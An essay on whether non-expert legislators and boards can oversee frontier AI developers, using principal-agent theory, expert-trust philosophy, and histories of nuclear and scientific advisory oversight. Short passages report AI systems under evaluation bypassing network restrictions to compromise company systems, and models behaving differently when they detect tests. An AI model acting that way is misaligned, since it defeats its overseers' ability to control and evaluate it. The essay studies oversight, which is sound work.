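# Can non-experts oversee the development of frontier AI?

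## What it takes for a non-expert to oversee experts

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legal authority over these frontier developers belongs mostly to people outside the field. Legislators write the statutes that bind the companies, presidents and ministers issue orders and direct agencies, and judges decide who pays when a product does harm. A company's board of directors can, at least on paper, overrule or dismiss its chief executive. Few of these people have trained a model or could judge the technical work of those who do.

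Non-expert overseers still have to make technical decisions. Under the European Union's AI Act as adopted in 2024, a company whose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train (a rough measure of its capability) must notify the European Commission, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, attack it deliberately to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents. Public officials then have to decide whether the tests were good, what result should hold up a release, and whether the safeguards would withstand a determined user. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared such rules in the EU, the United States and China with the research available at the time. They found that many of the necessary methods were underdeveloped or missing, and that governments were short of people who could apply them. Toner (2024), who had spent two and a half years on OpenAI's board,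 described similar problems to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*. She said that experts disagree sharply about what to expect from AI, and that there is no "high-quality, neutral methodology to adjudicate between views". She added that without independent audits, lawmakers have to rely on what the companies say about themselves.

### Formal and real authority

Social scientists describe this situation in terms of a principal and an agent. The principal has the right to decide and delegates work to someone else. The agent does the delegated or supervised work and usually knows more about it. There is an information asymmetry between them because the agent knows things relevant to the decision that the principal does not. Patients and surgeons have this relationship, as do shareholders and managers. A legislature and a private AI company fit the terms less neatly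 because the legislature never hired the company, but the difficulty is the same. A lay principal is in a worse position than most because it could not do or directly evaluate the agent's technical work even if it had every document.

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, an agent investigates several possible projects and recommends one. The principal can overrule the agent at will, and she can investigate the projects herself, though this takes time and effort. If she learns which project suits her best, she picks it. If she learns nothing, she approves whatever the agent proposes, for fear that her own blind choice would be worse. The agent then has real authority, although the principal keeps formal authority.

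The model is simple enough to put numbers in. Let E be the chance that the principal learns the facts and e the chance that the agent does. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth, on average, a fraction α of that. Leaving aside the cost of her own study, she can expect to gain

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Suppose a busy board understands one proposal in ten (E = 0.1), its managers understand nine in ten (e = 0.9), and their interests half coincide (α = 0.5). The board makes its own choice 10% of the time, the managers get their way 81% of the time, and in the remaining 9% nobody knows enough to propose anything. If the board's preferred project is worth 100 to it (B = 100), its expected payoff is 50.5. Overload and urgency both lower E. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who wait for the annual report and then have no time to do anything except approve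 it.

The model assumes that the agent's favourite project is always worth something to the principal, so approving it beats doing nothing. That could easily be false for an AI system that might do great harm, and an uninformed principal would then do better to refuse everything. Refusing takes no technical knowledge, but it blocks safe systems along with dangerous ones. A legislature that would never accept this would be left approving systems it can't evaluate.

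The alternative is to learn more. The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for a legislature to do this. Police-patrol oversight is routine inspection, whether or not anyone has complained. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list its usual forms: reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. Fire-alarm oversight starts with a complaint from an outsider or insider, or with an incident. The legislature makes it possible for citizens and interest groups to watch and object, and then responds when they do. In frontier AI, a government team that tests every new model is an example of police-patrol oversight, and a law that protects employees who report dangers is an example of the fire-alarm kind.

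Alarms suit non-expert overseers because they don't need to know where to look, but someone still has to recognise the warning signs. Between May and July 2026, AI systems under evaluation at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, even though they were specialists looking at their own network.

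### The sceptical argument

Long before AI, people doubted whether non-experts could oversee experts at all. The sociologist Max Weber argued that bureaucracies keep their knowledge secret to strengthen their hand, and that a legislature that delegates to them gives its power away. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, stated that Weber would be right when the agent has so much hidden knowledge that legislators cannot tell its helpful actions from its harmful ones. Legislators may then keep every power to reward and punish the agent, but not know whether to reward or punish it.

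For frontier AI, the argument runs like this:

1. To oversee work, one must be able to tell when it is going wrong.
2. In frontier AI, that takes technical judgement.
3. Lay principals lack technical judgement.
4. They cannot borrow it, because choosing a reliable expert itself takes expertise.

If all of this is true, then legislators, ministers and directors have formal authority over frontier AI and nothing more.

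Overseers must be able to tell good work from bad. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses this premise to compare six AI governance arrangements. COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is at the easy end. Untrained volunteers predict about as well as COMPAS does, and only a trade secret, which the law could lift, keeps outsiders from checking it. Frontier models are at the hard end. Disclosure may no longer be enough for them, partly because some models behave differently when they detect a test. The US Food and Drug Administration falls in between. Its reviewers can still assess most of the narrow AI devices that reach them, and Rost rates its accountability as strong, though all the paper's ratings are one author's judgement.

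Most members of Congress could not assess an application for a new medical device, but they oversee the FDA, whose reviewers can. So somebody in the chain of oversight has to be able to tell when the work is going wrong, but this doesn't mean the person at the top has to.

Some failures can be spotted without technical judgement. Toner told the senators that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done, when it should be the other way round. A director can find that out from the schedule. They can also find out whether a company skipped tests it had promised or turned inspectors away. But they need technical judgement to tell whether the tests measured the right thing, and much of the difficulty in frontier AI is of that kind.

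Most lay principals lack technical judgement, though to varying degrees. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for knowing a field well enough to question its specialists competently without being able to do their work. Collins acquired it in gravitational-wave physics by spending decades among its physicists. In a blind test, most of the specialists who compared his written answers with a real physicist's could not tell which were his. The time this takes is an obstacle for oversight. A legislative committee's permanent staff might be able to acquire something similar, but a minister who changes department after two years does not have the time.

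All this weakens the argument but does not refute it. If lay principals really cannot draw on anyone else's judgement, the chain of oversight has no competent link they can rely on, and the other considerations hardly matter.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this difficulty the novice/2-expert problem. A novice has no opinions in a field, or none worth relying on. When two apparent experts in that field contradict each other, can the novice have good reason to believe one over the other while remaining a novice? John Hardwig, another philosopher, had described such trust as necessarily blind. Goldman thought the novice could use five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people in a position to rate them (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases,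 and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, examined the same list and concluded that anyone who didn't know whom to trust would need real expertise to apply it.

Suppose two researchers testify to a committee and disagree about whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

Most of what the witnesses say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check whether it is true. The committee can still watch how the exchange goes. If one witness answers every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, that is weak evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish mislead, and Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a good debater. Conducting the exchange in writing, with a few weeks for each reply,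 would make glibness count for less, but the committee would still be judging how the witnesses argue without being able to assess what they say.

Counting heads looks more promising, and here Goldman's treatment is mathematical. Say an expert calls a model safe 80% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it is not. Hearing "safe" from this expert should multiply the committee's odds that the model is safe by 80/20, or 4. A second expert, just as good and working independently, multiplies the odds by 4 again, for a total of 16. But if the second expert merely repeats the first, the repetition is equally likely whether the model is safe or not. It multiplies the odds by 1, and the total stays at 4. In general, where X and Y are the two experts, Y's agreement adds something only if

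P(Y says safe | X says safe, and it is) > P(Y says safe | X says safe, and it is not)

A guru with a thousand slavish followers therefore counts as one opinion. Before the committee can give weight to the number of experts who agree, it has to know how they formed their opinions, and Levy objects that only an insider could know that. Scientists constantly and properly rely on one another, and how much reliance is too much differs from field to field. The objection matters in frontier AI, where many of the specialists have worked for the same few companies.

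Credentials weed out obvious pretenders, but they mostly leave the novice with the similar problem of deciding whose ratings to trust. Levy points out that in lasting disputes, both sides tend to have excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigns to cast doubt on climate science.

Interests are easier for an outsider to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the work sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of the work sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs, but it is still worrying, and a reader can see that without knowing any oncology. It is also the reason to ask who chooses and pays an AI company's auditors. Levy replies that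 everybody has interests, since academic scientists seek grants and prestige. That is true, but it does not make all interests equally distorting, and comparisons like this one can help show how much they differ.

Goldman puts most hope in track records. Anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and a novice can establish that without learning any astronomy. Proven experts can then vouch for others, so a few good track records can help a novice identify many more experts.

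Levy answers that disputes last only where the experts' track records are themselves in dispute. Specialists still argue, for example, over whether the predictions about Covid lockdowns came true. Some forecasts about frontier AI are easy to check. A forecast that the next model will be able to do a certain task can be checked within months, often by a layperson. A forecast that a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe is much harder to check. A year without a catastrophe neither confirms nor refutes it, and by the time there is enough of a record to judge the forecast, it may be too late to use that record.

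Goldman called the outcome "decidedly mixed". Levy is gloomier, arguing that people use these signs to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so those who start out trusting the wrong people will go on to trust more of them. This description fits a private citizen with a search engine well, but a legislature is better placed. A juror, Goldman notes, cannot leave the courtroom to collect the witnesses' track records, but a committee can send its staff to collect them. It can also demand documents, take testimony under oath and write penalties into law. Using these powers changes what experts have reason to say.

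### Getting the truth from someone who knows more

Lupia and McCubbins describe three ways legislators can learn what an agent they have delegated to is doing. They can watch the agent themselves, which uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. They can ask the agent, who may not want to tell them. Or they can ask a well-informed third party, who may have aims of their own. Lying requires both an opportunity and a motive. The agent and the third party always have the opportunity, so whether they lie depends on their motives, which institutions can change.

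Slides by Lupia (2004) summarize the result that, without outside forces, speakers persuade only listeners who believe that the speakers share their interests and know the subject. Three outside forces can substitute for those beliefs: a chance that someone will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, and visibly burdensome effort by the speaker. Each can work even if the listener doesn't understand the subject. In a different article from their study of accountability, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) concluded that legislators who look docile often have substantial power over the experts they rely on.

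Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a recent example of costly effort. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, said the laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Someone who gives up a job at a frontier developer to say that probably means it, but could still be wrong.

Inspections and penalties can make a developer's safety claims carry some information, even for a principal who cannot understand the test report. Suppose a developer knows its model is unsafe and would gain 100 by releasing it as safe. If lying is never punished, the developer will call the model safe whether it is or not, and the principal learns nothing from the claim. Now suppose there is a 30% chance of an inspection that always exposes the lie, and the penalty is 400. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 400 = 120, which is more than the gain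 of 100, so on average the developer loses by lying.

If the inspectors detect only half of the lies they look into, the average cost of lying drops to 0.3 × 0.5 × 400 = 60, and lying becomes profitable again. This happens even though the principal knows as much about AI as before, because the inspectors are the ones who need the skill.

The principal can make up for poor inspectors with harsher penalties, but only up to a point. Raising the penalty to 800 brings the average cost of lying back to 120. This works if inspectors miss some unsafe models but never condemn a safe one. If their verdicts are no better than a coin toss, a developer with a safe model also faces an average penalty of 120, and will keep the model off the market if releasing it would bring in only 100. No penalty, however large, will deter only the developers of unsafe models if inspectors can't tell which models are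 unsafe.

The example assumes that the developer knows its model is unsafe, but a penalty for lying does nothing to prevent honest mistakes. Those may well be common, given Toner's testimony that even companies trying hard to do the right thing have no clear idea which tests are enough. The example also leaves out how the principal chooses the inspectors, and the claim that laypeople cannot pick a reliable expert applies to that choice too.

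A non-expert who relies on inspectors still has to judge whether they are competent, but this is easier than judging between two experts in a live dispute, because inspectors can be tested on problems with known answers. The principal can have one team plant faults in a model and count how many another team finds. That count is a track record in Goldman's sense, and anybody can understand it. A sceptic like Levy could fairly ask who decides whether the planted faults resemble real ones, which no lay principal can answer unaided. At some point the principal needs specialists who do not share the developer's interests, and has to find out case by case whether such people exist and will work for a government or a board.

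### Four questions to put to each case

Skilled inspectors are little use to an overseer who lacks the power to act on their findings or the will to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action in time to change the outcome. They want those people to be held accountable if they fail to do so. They say that at most frontier laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Lupia and McCubbins complain that optimists about legislatures took willingness for granted, assuming that because legislators have the means to deal with expert officials, they must be using them.

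Four questions distinguish these issues, and they apply equally to nuclear energy in the 1940s and to the licensing of private AI auditors.

- Could the overseers find out? This covers access to documents, sites and people, and whether anyone who saw trouble had a way to report it.
- Could they judge what they found? They might have done so themselves, or through someone whose competence they had good reason to trust.
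- Could they act? They needed the legal power to stop or change the work, and enough time to use it.
- Did they want to? Some overseers share the aims of the people they oversee, and some come to serve their interests, a state known as capture. Others have nothing to gain from a fight. An overseer who would rather not know can be hard to tell from one who cannot understand, and more technical training would help only the latter.

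## Congress and nuclear energy: the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977

For thirty years, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had almost everything that legislators lack in dealing with frontier AI. It oversaw the most secret technology the government owned, and no other committee could match its rights to information or its power over legislation. Hardly any of its eighteen members, nine from each chamber, had scientific training. Brien McMahon of Connecticut, its first chairman, was a lawyer. Chet Holifield of California, who led it for much of the 1960s, had made and sold men's clothing.

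### Why Congress gave the committee so much power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned the weapons laboratories, the reactors and the fissile material, and did much of its work in secret. Newspapers, universities and rival firms could not warn Congress about problems the law forbade them to know about. That ruled out most fire-alarm oversight, so Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to carry out an unusually strong form of police-patrol oversight.

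The Act required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. Legislators normally have to ask for information, and they can only ask about what they already suspect. Under the Act, the Commission had to volunteer information, and the committee expected to hear of important steps before they happened. In 1954 Congress extended the same duty to the Department of Defense for its nuclear work.

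Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, which could report it to both chambers. No other permanent joint committee of modern times could report bills; the others could only study and advise. From 1963 the Commission also needed the committee's authorisation for its whole budget, so an official who annoyed Holifield could expect to face him again when the next year's budget came up.

The committee had a permanent staff with security clearances and could hire whatever scientific consultants it wanted. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Congress was paying to raise the chance that the principal learns the facts. But only the committee's eighteen members benefited, while the other 500 or so legislators saw little of the secret material and had to oversee the committee as non-experts.

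### The inspection of NATO bases

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at bases across Western Europe, many of them for allied forces to use in a war. The ally supplied the aircraft or missile and its crew, but American soldiers were supposed to keep control of the warhead until fighting began, because the Atomic Energy Act did not allow the government to hand it over. Early that year the Eisenhower administration proposed putting American warheads on British fighters under British operational control, and the committee objected strongly.

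The dispute soon became public. James Ramey, the committee's executive director, recounted in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the committee discussed custody in a secret session on 2 February 1960, and that a well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning. He pointed out that officials from the executive branch had attended the session.

In November and December 1960, Holifield and four other members visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission and consultants from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories went with them. One of the consultants was Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs and had served in the New Mexico state senate. At least one problem they saw could be recognized without training in physics.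 Agnew later recalled seeing fighter-bombers with foreign markings, loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off, guarded by a single young American with a rifle.

Holifield sent the findings to the new president, John F. Kennedy, on 15 February 1961. In his letter for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), he called the custody system "fictional" and warned of accidental detonation and unauthorised use. He also complained that the Defense Department had not given the committee adequate information about the NATO arrangements, although the law required it. The members learned the facts only because they had the means to go and see for themselves.

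At a secret session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how the members had found a remedy. They had worried about espionage, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt" in countries with shaky governments. Agnew had suggested putting an electronic device on the weapons, with Americans holding the master control, so that anyone who seized a bomb could not set it off. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had already recommended coded locks in 1958, but the inspection gave the idea political backing.

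When the members got home, they talked to the Atomic Energy Commission, and its laboratories started developing the device. In its report to Kennedy, the subcommittee recommended the device. In June 1962, about eighteen months after the inspection, Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce them.

The members could see the danger, but they relied on Agnew for the technical judgement. They did not have to take his word for long, because the laboratories could build the lock and show whether it worked. Few disputes about AI safety can be settled so clearly. It also helped that Agnew and his colleagues had no reason to protect the Defense Department, whose arrangements he was criticising. If anything, the weapons laboratories stood to gain some work.

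The committee could not order anyone to install a lock, though, and presidents sometimes ignored it. In January 1961 Holifield asked the outgoing administration not to send Congress an agreement on nuclear cooperation with Italy until the committee had finished its study. Eisenhower sent it anyway, three days before leaving office. On 1 May 1962 officials told Holifield and other senior members, after the fact, of Kennedy's recent decision to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces, according to a memorandum of the meeting (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, 1962).

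By September the members were worried that the locks would be installed too widely. Holifield wanted them where foreign troops or saboteurs might reach a weapon, and saw no need for them on American ships. Lemnitzer agreed, fearing that an explosion or a communications failure could cut commanders off from headquarters and leave them with weapons they could not use. The inspection gave this fear some support, since at one base the members had found people relying on commercial telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. But a lock also stops an American officer from using a weapon without orders, a danger that exists on American ships too.

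The same session gives some idea of what legislators can do with plain questions. Representative Jack Westland had a friend who had been trying to sell missiles in Europe, so he asked whether an ally could simply buy fifty. Lemnitzer answered that the United States had a complete veto for the moment, but might lose some of that control if allies turned to Britain or France. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had probably studied these matters longer than some of the president's advisers, and he was quite possibly right.

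### Overseeing an industry it wanted to grow

The committee was much gentler with civilian nuclear power. Its members believed in atomic energy, and some had local reasons to. Clinton Anderson represented New Mexico, the home of Los Alamos, and Henry Jackson represented Washington, where the government made plutonium at Hanford. In 1956 leading Democrats on the committee thought the Commission was developing power reactors too slowly and proposed a bill to make the government build several itself. The Senate passed the bill, but the House defeated it.

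Harold Green, a lawyer who had worked for the Commission, and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal published the best-known critique, *Government of the Atom: The Integration of Powers*, in 1963. They argued that the committee had stopped acting as an outside check on the executive and become a partner in running the programme. It had a large part in setting the policy it was then supposed to review. And since it controlled most of what Congress knew about the atom, the rest of Congress could not check the committee.

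Their argument does not depend on bribery or industry pressure. The committee had shared the Commission's aims from the start, so this was not a typical case of capture. The importance of those shared aims became clearer after the book came out.

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory of the worst possible accident at a large reactor. The estimate was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after two members of the Joint Committee, which limited total compensation for a nuclear accident to $560 million, or 8% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Private insurers would not cover the full risk, and without a limit the power companies might not have built reactors.

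The Act was due for renewal, and in 1964 Brookhaven began to update its figures. Reactors had become much larger, and the drafts put the worst case at around 45,000 deaths. This assumed that nearly everything went wrong, and the researchers could not reliably say how likely that was. The Commission did not publish the study. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to Holifield in 1965 that the damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 figures, but that such an accident was very unlikely. The committee did not insist that the full study be made public, and Congress renewed the Act that year. The drafts came out only in 1973, after a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue.

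Holifield knew from Seaborg's letter that the results were worse than before, and he had the legal power to obtain them. He needed no technical knowledge to ask for the rest of the study, so it is hard to blame ignorance for his failure to do so. The committee had been willing to embarrass the Defense Department over custody, but a frightening study of reactors would have reflected badly on its own programme.

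The dispute over emergency cooling followed a similar course. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency systems must flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break with the steam and never reached the simulated core. The Commission issued interim safety rules, and environmental groups challenged them.

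The hearings that followed, in 1972 and 1973, took about 125 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The Union of Concerned Scientists led the technical case against the rules. Daniel Ford, who had trained in economics and worked with the physicist Henry Kendall, did much of the questioning. Several of the Commission's own safety researchers testified that they doubted the rules were adequate, and the Commission tightened them at the end of 1973.

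The Commission held these hearings because outsiders had forced the issue. The Joint Committee held its own long hearings on reactor safety in 1973 and 1974, after the doubts had become public. Ford and Kendall had less legal access to the Commission's researchers than the Committee did, but a stronger wish to find something wrong.

### Abolition, and the case for the committee

By the mid-1970s the committee had lost much of its protection. Holifield retired at the end of 1974. That same year, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in two so that one agency would no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power. The committee continued to oversee both successors. The campaign group Common Cause accused it of stacking its hearings with supporters of nuclear power. Other committees wanted a share of energy policy, which had become important after the 1973 oil crisis. The House took away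 the committee's power over legislation in January 1977, and the Senate soon did the same. Congress abolished it by law later that year and divided its work among several committees in each chamber.

The committee's defenders reasonably reply that Congress had made the growth of atomic energy national policy, and the committee was carrying that policy out. The committee also checked the Commission on several occasions. In 1956 the Commission's safety advisers said they could not yet be confident that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The Commission approved construction anyway and resisted releasing the advice. Anderson, then the committee's chairman, protested, and in 1957 Congress made the advisory group permanent by law and its reports on reactor licences public. Part of the Detroit reactor's core melted in 1966, but no one was harmed. As an example of the secrecy the committee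 faced, Ramey described an attempt to suppress unclassified information that fallout was somewhat more dangerous than people had thought. Ramey was not a neutral witness, since he had worked on the committee's staff, and his move from there in 1962 to become a Commissioner illustrates how close the two bodies were.

Later reformers still admired the design. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found congressional oversight of intelligence badly fragmented and suggested, as one remedy, a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. US law now also requires intelligence agencies to keep Congress "fully and currently informed".

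The defenders are right that the committee's powers were not the main problem. Reporting rights, clearances and consultants made the NATO inspection possible, and Holifield would not have been more interested in reactor accidents if the committee had been weaker. But Congress had given one small group a near-monopoly on those powers, so when that group did not want to investigate something, nobody else in Congress was well placed to do it.

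### The proposals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 several Democratic senators proposed a special committee for AI. The most specific plan came from Senator Ruben Gallego's office after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* proposed a committee with bipartisan membership and leadership that would have subpoena power, hold hearings and recommend legislation. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported a similar call from Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico on 29 September.

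The idea became part of a leadership contest in November, after Democrats won control of the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado had already said he wanted to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). On 19 November he wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking them to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace with AI (Hickenlooper, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press described Senate Democrats as debating how best to set up guardrails quickly (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

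Van Hollen replied on 22 November with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee. Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026) quotes his letter, which said the committee "should urgently examine whether to prohibit recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that build better versions of themselves. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (2026) reports that he also wanted to strengthen the existing committees and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995.

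Any new AI committee would have to work alongside the existing ones. In 1946 atomic energy was a new subject, and Congress could give all of it to one committee without taking much from the others. AI already concerns every standing committee in the Senate, as Van Hollen acknowledged, and their chairs have little reason to give up power over it. Hickenlooper tried to address this by saying that his committee would "complement" theirs. Schumer's spokesperson answered Van Hollen's plan by pointing to months of work with the incoming committee chairs. Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen as majority leader on 1 December, ABC News reported in *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

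A committee that only complemented others would be much weaker than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Van Hollen's version would resemble the Joint Committee in drawing members from both chambers, and both his and Gallego's would be bipartisan. Van Hollen wanted his committee to develop legislation, but it is unclear from the published accounts of his plan whether it could report bills to the floor. Recommendations from Gallego's committee would presumably go to other committees, which could ignore them. Hickenlooper did not explain what he meant by "power and resources". He did not mention security clearances, permanent staff or technical consultants, and without people like Agnew a committee might visit a frontier developer and learn very little.

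None of the senators' published plans includes a duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Gallego's subpoenas would help, but a subpoena works best when the committee already knows what to ask for. A duty to inform would be harder to impose now. The Atomic Energy Commission was a government agency that needed the committee's approval for its budget. Frontier developers are private companies with their own money, so Congress would have to pass a law requiring them to report and could not enforce it by threatening to cut their funding. The Senate could set up a select committee by itself, but creating that legal duty would also require the House and either the president's agreement or a veto override.

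Even a committee with all these powers could end up as friendly to its industry as Holifield's was. Gallego wanted his to study how the United States could set safeguards while remaining the leader in AI development, and Hickenlooper hoped his would position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. Members who want American companies to lead in AI may be slow to ask for a study that could hold those companies back. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974 by splitting the promotion and regulation of nuclear power between two agencies. None of the senators has suggested dividing an AI committee's work that way.

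## Scientific advisory committees to presidents and agencies

Presidents have much the same trouble with the executive branch that Congress had with the Atomic Energy Commission. The people who know most about a new weapon usually work for the department that wants it. One remedy is to ask scientists who work outside that department. These advisers can often get the relevant information and judge it, but only the official who asked for their advice can act on it, and that official may choose not to.

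### What a president gained from outsiders

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Dwight Eisenhower called in a group of scientists that Harry Truman had set up in 1951 and then ignored. According to *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007), the physicist I. I. Rabi urged Eisenhower at the meeting to appoint a science adviser, and James Killian, the president of MIT, proposed a committee to support the adviser. Within weeks Killian had the job and the group had moved into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who served two terms on the committee, recalled in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012) that its 18 members met for two days every month and had about a dozen panels of specialists working under them. All the members had high-level security clearances.

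Eisenhower wanted a ban on nuclear tests, and his science advisers gave him a second opinion on whether it was wise. In June 1955 he had discussed the idea with Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and with Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, two physicists closely tied to its weapons laboratories, and all three opposed it. In 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two arsenals compared, and how a ban would affect the laboratories. The committee then recommended an end to testing in principle, with one member dissenting. Killian, Rabi and Bethe told Eisenhower that American weapons were better and that a ban would preserve that lead. He left office without a treaty, but he no longer had to rely on the weapon-makers' judgment that a ban would be reckless.

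The physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974) explained in *Advice and Dissent* why a president who employs thousands of experts also needs outside advisers. Information rises through a bureaucracy by way of many officials, each of whom can delete something and few of whom have anything worth adding. Outside advisers can bypass these officials, and their careers don't depend on how their advice is received.

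Their best example is pesticides. The Department of Agriculture both promoted farming and regulated the chemicals, and its officials would not discuss the drawbacks of particular products. In 1962 Garwin handed out copies of Rachel Carson's *New Yorker* articles on DDT at a committee meeting. A panel spent eight months studying the subject and questioned Carson for most of a day. It told John F. Kennedy that the government should aim to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides, and in May 1963 he published the panel's report and asked the agencies to carry it out. But the panel took up the problem only after a popular writer had made it famous. While the panel was still working, the department sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with a chemical considerably more toxic than DDT, over the panel's vigorous objections.

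### The missile defence dispute

Garwin recalled that every year the Army had a plan for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles, and the committee's missile panel told the president how an enemy could defeat it. Decoys might fool the radars, or the attacker could send more warheads than the defence could handle. In 1965 the panel advised against deployment. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000), a collection of declassified documents, reports that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, accepted the panel's basic arguments.

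Two years later the political pressure was much stronger. McNamara invited every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director to give Lyndon Johnson their views. All of them opposed deployment except John Foster, the research director at the time. Johnson decided to build a "light" system anyway, officially against China. When McNamara announced it, he named seven of these scientists as opponents of a heavy system against Soviet missiles, but did not mention that six of them had also opposed the light one.

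Richard Nixon did not consult the committee before he renamed the system Safeguard in March 1969 and made its main task protecting Minuteman, the American land-based missile force. By then, however, the Senate had started hearing from the committee's former members. The Armed Services Committee had called no opponents of the system in 1968, but a subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee now called several, including Bethe, Killian and two other former presidential advisers. They testified that even Chinese missiles could get through, and that the system might set off a new arms race.

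The administration responded by citing its own experts, and Primack and von Hippel describe what happened when senators checked its claims. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said that he had talked to Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist. Two days later Panofsky told the senators that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He thought the decision to deploy was unwise. In 1970 Foster told the senators that even a panel made up mostly of opponents had reported that "this equipment will do the job". Two of its members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote to Gore that they had reported no such thing. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from any angle. The Pentagon released the report a month later. It showed that the panel thought a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman was possible,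 and had not agreed on whether Safeguard could protect cities from China.

Senators needed no physics to ask Panofsky whether he had said what Packard implied, though none of them could have calculated whether a radar would distinguish a warhead from a decoy. Asking experts directly gives non-expert overseers an easy and powerful check, provided that the experts are free to answer.

The former advisers' agreement was weaker evidence than their number suggested. Many had sat on the same committees and read the same reports, so by Goldman's reasoning their opinions were not all independent. Better evidence came from the contractors on the other side, who had designed the system. According to Burr, they also believed that its radars could not pick out the decoys.

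On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith of Maine to stop all spending on Safeguard. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* reported that Vice President Spiro Agnew then added a vote against it. A milder proposal to allow research but not deployment lost 49–51 the same day, according to Voteview's roll calls, and an attempt to stop the system's expansion lost 47–52 the next year.

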